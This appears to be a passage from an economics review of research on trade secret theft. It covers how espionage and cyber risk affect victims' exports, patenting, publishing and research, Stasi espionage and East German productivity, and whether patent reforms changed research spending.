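Kao and Tadepalli estimate that US exports of the targeted products were 40% lower ten years after the first theft in an industry. In a draft from less than three months earlier, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) had estimated a 60% drop. They also changed how they define the years before and after a theft, which may partly explain the difference. The estimate probably depends heavily on such choices, since it fell by a third between drafts.

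Even 40% is hard to reconcile with Kao and Tadepalli's results for individual companies. They found no effect on the revenue of the victims' competitors. If the victims supplied half of an industry's exports and lost 40% of their own exports, the industry's exports would fall by only 20%. Kao and Tadepalli point out that the victims are often very large and that many industries suffered several thefts. But the victims would have to supply nearly all of the exports for the two results to match.

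The thefts did not visibly increase China's exports. Its exports of the targeted products fell at first and later recovered, while its exports rose in industries where the thefts failed. Chinese companies may have used the stolen technology to supply their domestic market. The victims' exports to China fell by about 60% within five years, which fits this explanation, but their US sales fell by about as much.

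### Little visible reorganization

Kao and Tadepalli examined whether companies became less open after being spied on, for example by patenting less, avoiding foreign partners or leaving the country that spied on them. They tracked victims from the year the espionage ended, which was their best estimate of when the company found out. They combined five measures of openness into an index and could rule out a fall of more than 0.04 standard deviations over eight years.

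Victims' patents per dollar of research did not fall, and may have risen. But patents often come years after the research that led to them, so this ratio could rise even at a company that had become more secretive. If a company cuts its research budget from $100 million to $60 million but still files 40 patents a year from earlier work, its ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.67 patents per million dollars. If it keeps a quarter of these inventions secret, it files 30 patents and the ratio still rises, to 0.50. The delay therefore makes the ratio a poor test of secrecy, although Kao and Tadepalli argue that it strengthens their conclusion that victims did not become more secretive. A rise could also mean that victims began to patent what they used to keep secret, which would itself be a form of reorganization.

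Victims that continued to patent were no less likely to name inventors living in China on their patents, and Chinese companies were no less likely to cite the victims' patents. The victims also did not leave the Chinese market, sell in fewer regions or reduce their number of product lines.

Kao and Tadepalli studied hiring using visa records of foreign graduates who stay in the US to work after their studies. Relative to revenue, victims employed as many Chinese graduates with advanced science and engineering degrees as before. The estimate is precise, but they report it in standard deviations, so it is unclear how large a change in the number of jobs it could have missed.

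Based on LinkedIn profiles, victims had 50% fewer Asian scientists and 30% fewer other scientists five years after the espionage ended. The difference between the two groups is marginally significant. Kao and Tadepalli attribute it to Asian scientists having better job offers elsewhere, citing employee reviews that did not become more negative about diversity and inclusion. The reviews are weak evidence, since rejected applicants would not write them. The analysis also depends on a language model and a statistical model to estimate ratings from the text of reviews before 2020.

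Victims rarely discussed the thefts with investors. Kao and Tadepalli compared 16,350 features of the language in earnings calls and found only two differences between victims of successful thefts and victims of failed ones, one in formatting and one in the use of the word "while." But they analyzed only the first 16,000 characters of each transcript, which probably leaves out many of the analysts' questions. Executives also have good reason not to describe their security in public.

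Kao and Tadepalli could not observe companies' internal access controls. A company that lost designs on an employee's thumb drive would probably start by blocking thumb drives and limiting who can open the files. They consider it unlikely that victims responded mainly in such ways, because earlier research shows that patents, collaborations and international business are central to the flow of knowledge. But that importance gives victims a reason to continue those activities and tighten internal access instead. The results are therefore good evidence that victims did not retreat from patenting, collaboration and international business, but they provide almost no evidence about internal security.

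### Why victims may not have responded

Kao and Tadepalli suggest that victims "bury their heads in the sand." Executives may avoid visible changes because they don't want to alarm shareholders. The managers closest to the stolen project may play down the theft to protect their careers, or the company may be too confident that it can stay ahead. In April 2026, a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that executives focus on quarterly earnings, while "espionage can be a five year problem."

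It can also be reasonable for a company to change nothing after a theft. Suppose it has a 20% chance of another theft, which would cost it 24% of its earnings. Ending its work with Chinese inventors would lower that chance to 15% and reduce its expected loss by 1.2% of earnings (0.05 × 24%). If those inventors add more than 1.2% to earnings, the company is better off continuing to work with them.

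Another possibility is that the company learned little from the theft. A semiconductor company that has watched spies target its competitors for years may already have chosen its precautions with that risk in mind. To test this, Kao and Tadepalli looked at how other companies responded to the first publicly known theft in their industry, when the news should have been most surprising. These companies did not become less open to foreign collaboration either, though they may have known about earlier thefts that never became public.

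Victims may also have responded in ways that cancel out on average, for example if one company closes its laboratory in China and another expands there to monitor its partners more closely. For *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*, Glennon, Gross and Sheer (2021) interviewed managers and collected 243 theft cases, and they report that every company seemed to be doing something different. They concluded that there may be no systematic answer and began to study semiconductor companies one at a time. Among other things, they planned to measure whether victims divide their research into more separate parts, which could be a sign of compartmentalization. This was work in progress, and only 62 of the affected organizations were listed American companies with patents.

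### Innovation and share prices

Two earlier studies each examined a single outcome. One of them, *Corporate Espionage and Innovation* (Curti et al., 2024), used 52 incidents to study how innovation responded to the theft of trade secrets. The effect on innovation may differ from the effect on research spending, because a company that drops its least promising projects to cut its research budget by 16% may lose much less than 16% of its innovation.

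Michaelides and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Trade Secrets*, used 72 incidents to infer what secrets are worth from changes in the victims' market value. If a $10 billion company loses 2% of its value on news of a theft, investors seem to put the loss at $200 million. This method works only if the news surprises investors and they understand what the thief took.

Searle and Vivian studied share prices around the announcement of 100 criminal cases and found no significant average effect. But Kao and Tadepalli estimate that share prices fall by roughly 4% in the week after a successful theft becomes public, though they call this estimate noisy. A sample of 100 cases should be large enough to detect such a fall. If a typical share moves by about 5% in a week for unrelated reasons, the average of 100 shares has a standard error of about 0.5%.

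The two samples probably contain different kinds of theft. Kao and Tadepalli studied foreign espionage, including hacking that never led to a prosecution, while many criminal cases involve American competitors. Many of the criminal cases may also involve secrets worth little to a large company. The theft of a $5 million secret from a company worth $50 billion should lower its share price by 0.01%, which no study could detect. A prosecution is also partly good news for the victim, because it may stop the thief from using the secret.

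The announcement also comes late. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, the median theft became public 2.2 years after it began. They estimate that within two years of the start of a theft, victims had lost 20% to 30% of their market value relative to the normal return on their shares. If investors had noticed the falling sales, news of the theft would have explained a loss already reflected in the share price.

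However, the estimate of 20% to 30% is fragile because Kao and Tadepalli calculated each company's normal return from only the 30 days before the espionage began and projected it over the next two years. If a company's shares happened to beat the market by 0.04% a day during those 30 days, the projection could extend that outperformance over about 500 trading days. If the shares then only matched the market, they would appear to have lost 20%.

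## How firms respond to the risk of cyber theft

The espionage victims that Kao and Tadepalli studied may have cut research because they had lost about 40% of their revenue, not because they feared another theft. A company that has lost nothing to theft can only be reacting to the risk of it. Its decision to start a project depends on how likely it thinks a theft is. Economists can't observe that belief, so several have tried to infer it from what companies write about hackers in their annual reports.

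### Scoring a company's exposure

The simplest way to score a company's exposure to cyber risk is to count the cybersecurity terms in its 10-K, the annual report in which listed US companies describe the risks they face. Lattanzio and Ma (2020), in *Corporate Innovation in the Cyber Age*, searched 10-Ks from 2001 to 2018 for terms from a US government cybersecurity glossary and an earlier study, and gave higher scores to companies that used more of them.

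Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, instead scored each company from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording about risks matched that of companies that hackers went on to attack. For example, if hackers broke into a hotel chain in 2015, another company would get a high score if its 2015 report described its risks in much the same words as the hotel chain's 2014 report. They found 69 major attacks between 2005 and 2018, according to HKU Business School's *Cybersecurity Nightmares and How To Avoid Them*.

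These texts do contain some information about risk. Lattanzio and Ma's score predicts data breaches, and Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun found in *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* that a similar score based on executives' calls with investors predicts cyber attacks. In *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022) studied what managers disclosed after a breach and concluded that the risk sections are informative.

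But the score depends on what a company writes about hackers, so it is not a probability of theft. In one sample that used the Florackis score, the median was 0.3, the standard deviation was 0.22, and more than a quarter of the observations were 0. A score of 0 probably means that the company wrote little or nothing about hackers, not that it faced no risk from them. A company could therefore raise its score by more than one standard deviation just by adding a paragraph that its lawyers recommended.

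### More patents from the same budget

Lattanzio and Ma found that companies with higher exposure to cyber risk filed more patents but did not spend more or less on research. They compared each company with itself in other years, after removing changes common to its industry or its state. In a conference poster, they report that a one-standard-deviation rise in the exposure score was associated with 6.04% more patents. They describe the same pattern in the published version, *Cybersecurity risk and corporate innovation* (2023).

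They conclude that companies patent more because they no longer trust secrecy. This would be the reverse of the shift towards secrecy that *Secrecy and Patents* found after states strengthened trade secret law. The effect was strongest in high-technology industries, at companies close to default, and at companies incorporated in states with weak trade secret law. The last result best fits the explanation, because a company that can't rely on the courts has more to lose if hackers take its secrets. However, many companies incorporate in Delaware and do their research elsewhere, so a company's state of incorporation is a poor guide to where it keeps its secrets.

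The number of patents could also rise without any change in what companies keep secret. Lattanzio and Ma found that exposed companies filed simpler patents. They also found that these companies' average patenting time fell by 8.32%, which they take as a sign that companies file earlier in development. A company that splits one invention into two simple patents doubles its count. Filing earlier also raises the count temporarily. If a company makes 100 inventions a year and starts filing each one two months sooner, it will file about 117 patents in the year of the change and 100 a year after that.

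The null result for research spending is compatible with a small cut. In the model from the first section, with a 20% loss of earnings and b = 0.5, raising the chance of theft from 3% to 5% should reduce research by only about 0.8%. Ordinary changes in budgets would easily hide a cut of that size.

Returns on research fell by 0.75% for the same rise in the score. This loss is small, since a return of 20% would become 19.85%, or 19.25% if the figure is in percentage points. In *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (2020), an article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lattanzio and Ma attribute the fall to the patents, which show less innovative companies how to follow the leaders.

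In their poster, Lattanzio and Ma go further and call the extra patenting "sub-optimal," but the fall in returns doesn't show this. Returns would also fall if hackers stole some of the results, or if security rules slowed the researchers down. Even the best response to a threat can leave a company worse off than it would be without the threat. To establish that companies patent too much, Lattanzio and Ma would have to show that the companies would have earned more by keeping the inventions secret.

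### A possible rise in research

Gomes, Mihet and Rishabh (2023), in *A Growth and Innovation Model of the Modern Data Economy*, found that research rose with exposure to cyber risk. They compared each company's Florackis score for 2007 to 2018 with its research and patents in the following year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with about 3% more research and 5% more patents, with patents weighted by later citations.

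Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about zero to 6% for research and just above zero to 9% for patents. The rise in research is significant only at the 10% level, and a related measure that allows for the aging of past research shows no significant rise. The research estimate is therefore only weak evidence against Lattanzio and Ma's finding of no change.

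The two studies also made different comparisons. Lattanzio and Ma removed changes shared by companies in the same industry each year, while Gomes and colleagues removed only changes shared by all companies. If software companies were expanding their research during these years and also writing more about hackers, this would raise the estimate of Gomes and colleagues but not that of Lattanzio and Ma.

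The studies' findings on productivity also seem to conflict. Gomes and colleagues report that research became about 4% more productive, but they measured productivity as the number of patents from a given amount of research. A company that files more patents, but simpler ones, will look more productive by this measure even if it earns less from each dollar of research.

Gomes and colleagues explain the rise in innovation with a model in which companies use customer data to improve their products. Hackers steal or destroy some of the data, so companies invest in security and sometimes discover a new product in the process. The new products generate more data, which attracts more hackers and leads to more investment in security. A later paper by the same group gives the example of Amazon, which developed a technology to transmit financial information securely and then built its 1-Click ordering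 system on it.

The model can't show how often this happens, because it assumes that investment in security has some chance of producing a new product. The data provide limited evidence that it does happen. Companies with high scores filed more security patents than others in their industry, but the increase was no longer significant when Gomes and colleagues compared each company with itself over time.

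If the explanation is right, the effect should be larger at companies that depend on data. Gomes and colleagues counted a company as data-intensive if it had patents on artificial intelligence or described its business in similar terms to companies that did. About 40% of the sample met this definition. Citation-weighted patents rose by about 7% at these companies and did not rise at the others. But when Gomes and colleagues weighted patents by their value to shareholders, the increases were about 7% at data-intensive companies and 4% at the others, too close to show that the two groups differ. They report this comparison only for patents, so it doesn't show whether data-intensive companies also accounted for the rise in research.

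### How the result changed

Later versions of the paper no longer claim that the average company innovates more. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (March 2024) concluded in *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation* that the risk of losing data reduces the average company's stock of knowledge and slows its growth. They found an exception among companies that use artificial intelligence intensively. Mihet, Jang-Jaccard and Rishabh (2025) likewise concluded in *Cyberrisk and AI Firms* that cyber threats typically suppress innovation, but not at AI-intensive companies. This exception did not extend to companies that used AI without developing their own.

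By December 2024, *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth* (2023) had a new method and a fourth author, Anastassia Fedyk. Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues replaced the exposure score with state laws that require companies to tell people when someone gains unauthorized access to their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to follow, in 2018. The laws made breaches more expensive, so companies had more reason to prevent them.

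Fedyk and colleagues expected the laws to help companies whose security experts also work on other inventions. They classed an inventor as a security expert if at least 10% of the inventor's patents were about data security. They calculated the share of these experts on the teams behind each company's other patents, and compared companies in the top quarter with the rest. After the laws, companies in the top quarter gained 10 to 20 citation-weighted patents a year. The others lost one or two, a change that was not significant in every version of the analysis.

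The larger gain is 116% of the average for all companies, which overstates the effect on the companies that gained. Only about 19% of the yearly observations include any patents. If companies in the top quarter filed all the patents, they would average about 69 a year, and a gain of 20 would be 29%. Some of the gain may also come from how Fedyk and colleagues grouped the companies. A company joins the top group permanently once it qualifies, even if that happens after the law takes effect, so a company that was already expanding its patenting could join because of that expansion.

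### Know-how or customer data

The notification laws cover personal data, so a company that loses a secret formula usually doesn't have to notify customers. The latest version of the paper is therefore about the cost of losing customers' data, and contains little about how companies respond when they expect someone to steal their research.

The exposure scores have a similar problem. The Florackis score is based on attacks in which outsiders obtained personal information. A retailer that stores millions of card numbers should therefore score high, while a chip designer with a dozen customers might score low, even if its designs are foreign spies' main target. Lattanzio and Ma used more general keywords, but they checked their score against data breaches. The law often requires companies to report breaches of personal data, so these are easier to find than thefts of know-how.

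Gomes and colleagues cite further evidence that hackers in the known cases were mostly not after research. Companies that spend more on research tend to have higher exposure scores, but they were no more likely to be attacked. For many companies, the main damage from a breach may be to their reputation. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) analyze breaches this way in *Hacking corporate reputations*.

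Other studies suggest that know-how does attract hackers. Scherbina and Schlusche found that companies with intellectual property face a higher risk of cyber incidents. Ettredge, Guo and Li found the same for companies that mention trade secrets in their annual reports, according to the American Accounting Association's *Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (2018). But hackers may also attack such companies for their customer data.

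The scores probably measure a company's general dependence on computers and data, with fear of losing know-how as one part of it. This makes the link with patents harder to interpret. Suppose a retailer opens an online store and starts to hold customers' card numbers. It writes more about hackers as a result, and it also hires engineers who patent new software. Its score and its patents both rise, although it never worried that anyone would steal its research. Comparing the company with itself over time doesn't solve this problem, because these changes all happen in the same years.

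### Fewer scientific papers

Companies also publish fewer scientific papers after a data breach in their industry, according to a study by Tim Martens, Christelle Alkhoury, Xiaochi Ge and Christoph Sextroh that Martens describes in an article for Bocconi University. A breach at one company can make its competitors more worried about hackers without taking anything from them, so their response is a better measure of the effect of expected theft than the victim's. The competitors have reason to worry, since Scherbina and Schlusche found that a company's risk rises after an incident at an economically linked company.

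Publishing fell more when the breach exposed personal details such as employees' passwords. Martens suggests that companies are protecting their employees as well as their ideas. A scientific paper names the people who did the work, which could help a hacker decide whose account to break into.

Martens estimates that the lost papers cost society hundreds of thousands of dollars per breach, at most about a fifth of the $4.88 million he cites as the average cost to the company. The estimate is rough because the value of a paper to other researchers is hard to measure.

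### Why patents and papers can move in opposite directions

Companies afraid of hackers file more patents and publish fewer papers. Both reveal what a company knows, but only a patent gives it the right to stop others from using the invention. Suppose an invention is worth $80 million with a patent and $100 million as a secret, but only $50 million if the secret is stolen. With a 20% chance of theft, the secret is worth $90 million on average, so the company keeps it. With a 50% chance, the secret is worth $75 million on average, so the company patents the invention.

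Unlike a patent, a scientific paper gives a company no right to stop others from using its invention. Publishing may bring the company $3 million in benefits, for example by attracting good scientists, but it also helps hackers work out where to look. If the paper adds four percentage points to the chance of a theft that would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $2 million, which is less than the benefit, so the company publishes. If hackers become more active and the paper adds eight points, the expected loss rises to $4 million and the company doesn't publish. Patenting can also delay papers, because in most countries an inventor who publishes first can no longer get a patent.

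A change in what companies research could also explain both results. A company that expects its research to be stolen may prefer projects that pay off before anyone can copy them. It would do less basic science, which leads to papers, and more small improvements, which lead to simple patents. Its research budget could stay the same while its returns fell, as Lattanzio and Ma found.

The existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they measured patents and papers separately. If companies are doing the same research and only changing how they protect it, they should publish fewer papers on a subject and patent more. If they are abandoning basic research, both papers and patents should decline in the subjects where research takes longest to yield a return.

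## East German espionage and research in the country that stole

Theft can also change how much research the thief does, because a country that gets a design from its spies no longer has to develop it. East Germany is an unusually well-documented case, because its foreign intelligence database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what East Germany gained from spying on the West between 1970 and 1989.

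### The intelligence database

The Ministry for State Security (Stasi) logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. For each item, staff recorded the source, the date and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM." In a draft of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report that most informants were salaried employees, typically engineers or scientists, and that half of them sent four items or fewer. The most productive informant, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

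East German companies could also place orders. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. In 1988, informants delivered several items for his order.

Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned those they could to 16 industries. This let them classify 151,627 items, about two-thirds of which concerned computers and electronics. They then compared the flow of information to each industry with that industry's productivity in East and West Germany.

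### The regression

Total factor productivity is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Suppose output per worker rises by 10% and capital per worker by 15%. If each 1% of extra capital raises output by a third of 1%, capital accounts for five percentage points of the growth and productivity for the other five.

Glitz and Meyersson defined the gap in an industry as the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. Their regression is:

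change in gap = ρ × espionage + η × patent gap − θ × current gap + industry effect + year effect.

The change in the gap covers the next three years. Espionage is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. The patent gap is a proxy for differences in research, and the current gap accounts for lagging industries tending to catch up. The last two terms remove lasting differences between industries and changes common to all industries in a given year.

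In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate ρ at −0.052, which means that espionage narrowed the productivity gap between West and East Germany. A one-standard-deviation increase in espionage, or 1.4 items per million euros, reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7% over three years, for example from 3 to about 2.8.

### Whether espionage caused the gain

The number of items and the gap could be related for other reasons. When West German companies invent more, the gap widens and informants have more to steal, so espionage would look less useful than it was. The Stasi may also have targeted industries that East Germany was already building up, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

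To deal with these problems, Glitz and Meyersson used two instruments, as Png did in his study of patenting. The first uses only informants who were already active in 1970. If 30% of what these informants sent that year concerned chemicals, the prediction is that 30% of what they sent in later years did too. The Stasi changed its priorities mainly by recruiting new informants, so this prediction shouldn't reflect its later plans.

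The second instrument uses productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect would be too large if West German counterintelligence had caught more spies in industries that were about to advance quickly, but Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of this.

The estimate of ρ is −0.072 with the first instrument and −0.120 with the second, so the main estimate doesn't seem too large, although both instrumented estimates are imprecise. Because the data cover only 16 industries, Glitz and Meyersson used a stricter test of significance. The main estimate remains significant under this test, with a p-value of 0.011, but the instrumented estimates have p-values of about 0.15.

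In a placebo test for the 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson replaced East Germany with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. The average estimate was not statistically significant, but it was about 40% as large as the East German estimate and too imprecise to be clearly different from it.

The result also depends on how they measured espionage. It is significant if they divide the number of items by the industry's output in an earlier year, but not if they divide by the number of workers or don't divide at all. It is also not significant when they measure changes over one year or five years instead of three. The evidence that East Germany gained is therefore reasonably good, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

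### How much East Germany gained

Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, according to Glitz and Meyersson. By the measure in their 2017 draft, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, so without espionage the figure would have been about 30%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15%, measured from the lower figure, and reports that it was worth roughly €10 billion a year.

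The 2017 draft put the loss without espionage at only about 6%, even though its estimate of ρ was almost the same (−0.049). Most of the difference probably comes from how Glitz and Meyersson added up the effects over two decades. The estimate of Europe's losses described earlier dates from 2018, so it could not have used the published figure. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* also used the draft's figure to calculate East Germany's gain in income, which would be higher with the published figure.

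Even the draft's estimate is much higher than the Stasi's own. By the late 1980s, the Stasi put the annual benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks. The draft's estimate for 1988 is 7.3 billion West German marks. That is nearly five times as much before converting currencies, and a West German mark cost about 4.4 East German marks on the unofficial market. An intelligence agency has good reason to exaggerate its achievements, so the Stasi's lower figure casts doubt on the larger estimates. But the Stasi may have counted only direct savings and missed the lasting effects on productivity.

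### What made stolen information useful

A few high-quality items seem to have produced most of the gain. From 1980, the Stasi's evaluators rated items on a five-point scale and gave only 2.8% of them the top mark. In the 2017 draft, a top-rated item narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as the average item, while items rated "average" or "valuable" had no clear effect.

However, items of low value also seem to have helped, and it is hard to explain why those that evaluators explicitly left unrated seem to have widened the gap. Glitz and Meyersson also had to guess many ratings from the informant's other reports. The finding that the best items mattered most is plausible, but the ratings are too noisy to show how few of those items would have been enough.

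Information was also more useful in industries where East Germany was close to the West's level. Glitz and Meyersson divided their data into four groups by the size of the gap between East and West Germany. One more item of information per million euros of output reduced West Germany's lead by about 32% in the group with the smallest gaps. In the group with the largest gaps, the reduction was only about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that engineers who are nearly level with their competitors can better understand a stolen design and have more of the skills needed to produce it.

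Diminishing returns could also explain this pattern. The four industries with the smallest average gaps (food, petroleum, mining and utilities) received only about 0.2 items per million euros, compared with 5.3 in electronics. If the first report on a process is worth more than the hundredth, an extra item would have been worth more in those four industries even if their engineers were no more capable.

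The electronics industry fits both explanations. Its early successes included copying IBM's 360 mainframe, and by 1973 the company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. The Stasi targeted this industry more than any other, but West German productivity still rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

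Advanced chips were particularly difficult to copy. The historian Kristie Macrakis, in a *Science* article excerpted by OODA Loop, says trying to make the memory chip required far greater investment in spies and in goods under Western embargo. She calls the computing effort a "fiasco." Making a chip from a design also requires manufacturing machines, which the embargo made hard to get, and experience running them.

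Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical espionage a failure and Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success, partly because they judge it by different standards. Espionage could raise productivity across many industries by helping them adopt methods already common in the West, and still fail to make East Germany one of the world's leading chipmakers.

### Less research of its own

East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that 100 additional pieces of information led to about 14 fewer patent applications over the next three years. This estimate is statistically significant under the stricter test (p = 0.047), and the estimated decline is larger with either instrument.

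Electronics companies received about 5.3 items and filed about 1.7 applications per million euros of output over a typical three-year period. Taken literally, the estimate means they would have filed about 46% more applications without espionage. But the flow of information to the industry never came close to stopping, so this figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of how much research East Germany gave up. An engineer who copies an IBM computer has little new to patent, so applications could fall even if the company kept its engineers and research budget. Glitz and Meyersson had to rely on patents because no consistent figures exist for research spending by industry. The Stasi claimed that espionage had saved about 75 million marks in research spending, but this is again its own assessment of its work. The evidence is therefore stronger for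 a fall in original research than for a fall in spending.

This lost research offset some of the gain from espionage. In the 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson simulated East Germany's productivity without espionage, first with its actual level of patenting and then with the additional patents they estimate it would have produced. The additional patents made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by removing espionage. This calculation is uncertain because the estimated effect of patents on East German productivity is not statistically significant.

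The simulation also stops in 1989, so it leaves out any later harm from neglecting research. After German reunification in 1990, East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with Western companies that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether the East German companies' dependence on espionage contributed to their poor performance after 1990. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage is a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

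### Research by the West German victims

The study contains little evidence about how theft affects the victim's research. In the 2017 draft, espionage had no effect on West German patenting, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 6% for a one-standard-deviation increase in espionage. But this result is for whole industries, so it can't show whether the companies that lost secrets cut their research budgets. A few victims could have done so while the rest of the industry carried on.

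The victims also had little reason to cut research, because the two Germanies rarely competed for customers. In the model from the first section, the chance of theft (p) was high but the share of earnings lost (d) was close to zero, so research should barely change. Few of the informants were exposed, so many companies probably didn't know they were victims. A company that expected a thief to compete for its customers might therefore still cut research, even though the theft had no effect on research in West Germany.

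Even in the published version, it is unclear whether competition increased. Exports of East German products seem to have grown more where informants had sent more information, but the increase isn't statistically significant under the stricter test and disappears with one of the instruments. Kao and Tadepalli likewise found no visible rise in China's exports after recent thefts.

### Differences from other countries

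The Diplomat notes that East Germany's spies shared a language with their targets, and that its economy was more like West Germany's than the Soviet economy was like America's. The Soviet Union also stole Western technology, but this often led to technical dead ends.

Under central planning, the Stasi could send a stolen document to every state-owned company that might use it, whereas a company in a market economy would normally keep it from competitors. But managers in a planned economy are under less pressure to improve on a copy. A private company that steals a design may have to continue its own research because competitors can steal the same design or develop a better one. Theft might therefore displace less research in a market economy than it did in East Germany.

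The Western embargo also blocked many legal ways to acquire technology. China, by contrast, has received large amounts of foreign investment and technology from Western companies, so stolen information may account for a smaller part of its progress. Glitz and Meyersson did not find that espionage had a larger effect in industries where East Germany imported much less than West Germany, as would be expected if the embargo made espionage more valuable. But the embargo restricted the whole country's access to technology, so comparing industries within East Germany can't show how much the country would have gained from espionage under open trade.

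## Patent reforms and research spending

Patent reforms are relevant to theft because both change how much of an invention's profit the inventor keeps. Reforms also happen publicly on known dates, and economists have studied them for far longer than trade secret law. In the model from the first section, a reform raising the share of earnings a firm keeps from 80% to 88% would increase research by 21% if b = 0.5. But when Japan broadened its patents in 1988, research spending did not visibly change in response.

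### Japan's 1988 reform

A patent's claims define what it covers. Before 1988, a Japanese patent could normally contain only one independent claim, and that claim was narrow. If a new material could contain from 10% to 50% of some ingredient, the patent covered only the exact percentage the inventor had used. Critics called this the sashimi system because each patent covered only a thin slice of an invention. Fusion Systems, a small American company, had filed 20 Japanese patents on its microwave lamp by 1983, but Mitsubishi Electric exploited the gaps between them by filing 139. American companies complained to their government, which pressed Japan to allow several claims in one patent.

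Sakakibara and Branstetter (2001), in *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?*, followed 307 listed Japanese manufacturers from 1981 to 1994. After adjusting for each company's sales and investment opportunities, they found that research spending rose 54% between 1981 and 1987, before the patent reform. Spending then fell about 3% in 1988 and barely changed in 1989. It started growing again in 1990, and by 1992, when a recession began, it was 20% above its 1987 level.

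The later growth could be a delayed response, since companies need time to plan and staff new projects. But spending grew by only about 4% a year between 1987 and 1992, compared with 10% a year between 1984 and 1987. Sakakibara and Branstetter also note that Japan's economic boom would have raised research spending around the time of the reform anyway, so they regard their estimates as an upper limit on its effect. Calling them an upper limit is too confident, because the reform applied to every company at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

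Comparisons between companies also show no sign that the reform increased research. Companies with many earlier patents should have gained the most from the reform, but they increased their research by about 8% less than the others. Drug companies gained up to five extra years of protection to make up for time lost to safety testing, but their research spending shows no significant increase. This result covers only 26 companies.

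The companies did put more claims in their patent applications, on average about one more in 1988 than in 1987 and nearly three more by 1994. Sakakibara and Branstetter calculate that a typical invention in 1993 cost 2.5 million yen to protect with a single patent, and would have cost 8.1 million yen with a separate patent for each claim. But companies can't have saved that much in practice, because the number of applications hardly changed, and it would have fallen sharply if they had been merging several patents into one. They seem to have used the extra claims mainly to get more protection.

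Interviews with patent managers at ten large companies suggest why the reform didn't lead to more research. Many companies hired outside agents to write their patents, in one case more than 90% of them, and the patent department often had little contact with the laboratory. The people choosing research projects may therefore have paid little attention to the reform, though they would find it harder to ignore the theft of their own designs.

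Japan continued to revise its patent law. In *Japan's Patent System and Business Innovation*, Motohashi attributes the growth in patent applications in the late 1990s to information technology and pharmaceuticals. Because the growth was concentrated in these two fields, it could have come from advances in them as easily as from the legal revisions.

### Reforms in 60 countries

*Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (Lerner, 2002) examines 177 changes in patent policy in the 60 largest economies between 1852 and 1998. These include changes to which inventions qualified for a patent, how long patents lasted, how much they cost and how soon owners had to put their inventions to use. Lerner left out reforms of patent breadth, such as Japan's, because companies can respond to them by combining the same inventions into fewer patents.

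Lerner compared patent applications two years before and two years after each change, and subtracted the growth expected from the trend in ten countries with long records. He also counted the applications that residents of the reforming country filed in Britain, where patent policy was fairly stable. If a reform in Italy leads Italians to invent more, they should apply for more patents in Britain too.

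| Average change in applications | After stronger protection | After weaker or mixed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, filing in Britain | −100 | −137 |
| Residents, filing at home | −932 | −408 |
| Foreigners, filing in the reforming country | +5,617 | +501 |

In the year of the policy change, the average numbers of applications were 739, 13,296 and 14,118 respectively. After protection became stronger, residents' applications fell by roughly 14% in Britain and 7% at home, while foreigners' applications rose by about 40%. A foreign company that sells little in the reforming country has no reason to invent more, but it has more reason to patent its existing inventions there. The jump in foreign applications suggests that the reforms made patents more valuable.

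The safest reading of these results is that residents' inventiveness did not visibly respond to the reforms. Residents' applications fell after protection became stronger, but their British applications also fell after reforms that weakened protection and after mixed reforms, so the fall doesn't show that stronger patents discourage invention. The fall at home also appears only after adjusting for trends. Without that adjustment, residents filed 2,424 more applications at home after protection became stronger. Lerner acknowledges that some effects could take more than five years to appear, and he had no data on research spending.

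Many of the reforms may also have been too small to matter much. Half of them changed how long patents last, and the last years of a patent are worth little when a company is deciding whether to do the research. Suppose an invention earns $1 million a year for as long as its patent lasts, and the company discounts future earnings at 10% a year. A 20-year patent is then worth $8.5 million today. Two more years would raise its value by 3%, to $8.8 million, and the model with b = 0.5 would predict about 6% more research.

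Theft can end those earnings much sooner. If it did so after five years, the invention would be worth only $3.8 million, or 55% less. Research spending could therefore respond weakly to longer patents and still respond strongly to theft.

Lerner's results also vary with a country's wealth. Stronger protection led to 636 more British applications than a weaker or mixed change did in a country three-quarters as rich as the world's richest, but no more in a country a quarter as rich. The 636 figure is hard to take literally, since the average was only 739, and Lerner found no such pattern in applications at home. But it makes sense that patents matter more where companies have the means to do research and customers can pay for the results.

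### Why reforms are not random

As with trade secret statutes, companies may lobby for stronger patents when they already have more inventions to protect, which makes a reform look more effective than it is. But if a government strengthens patents because its industries are falling behind, that decline can hide a real benefit.

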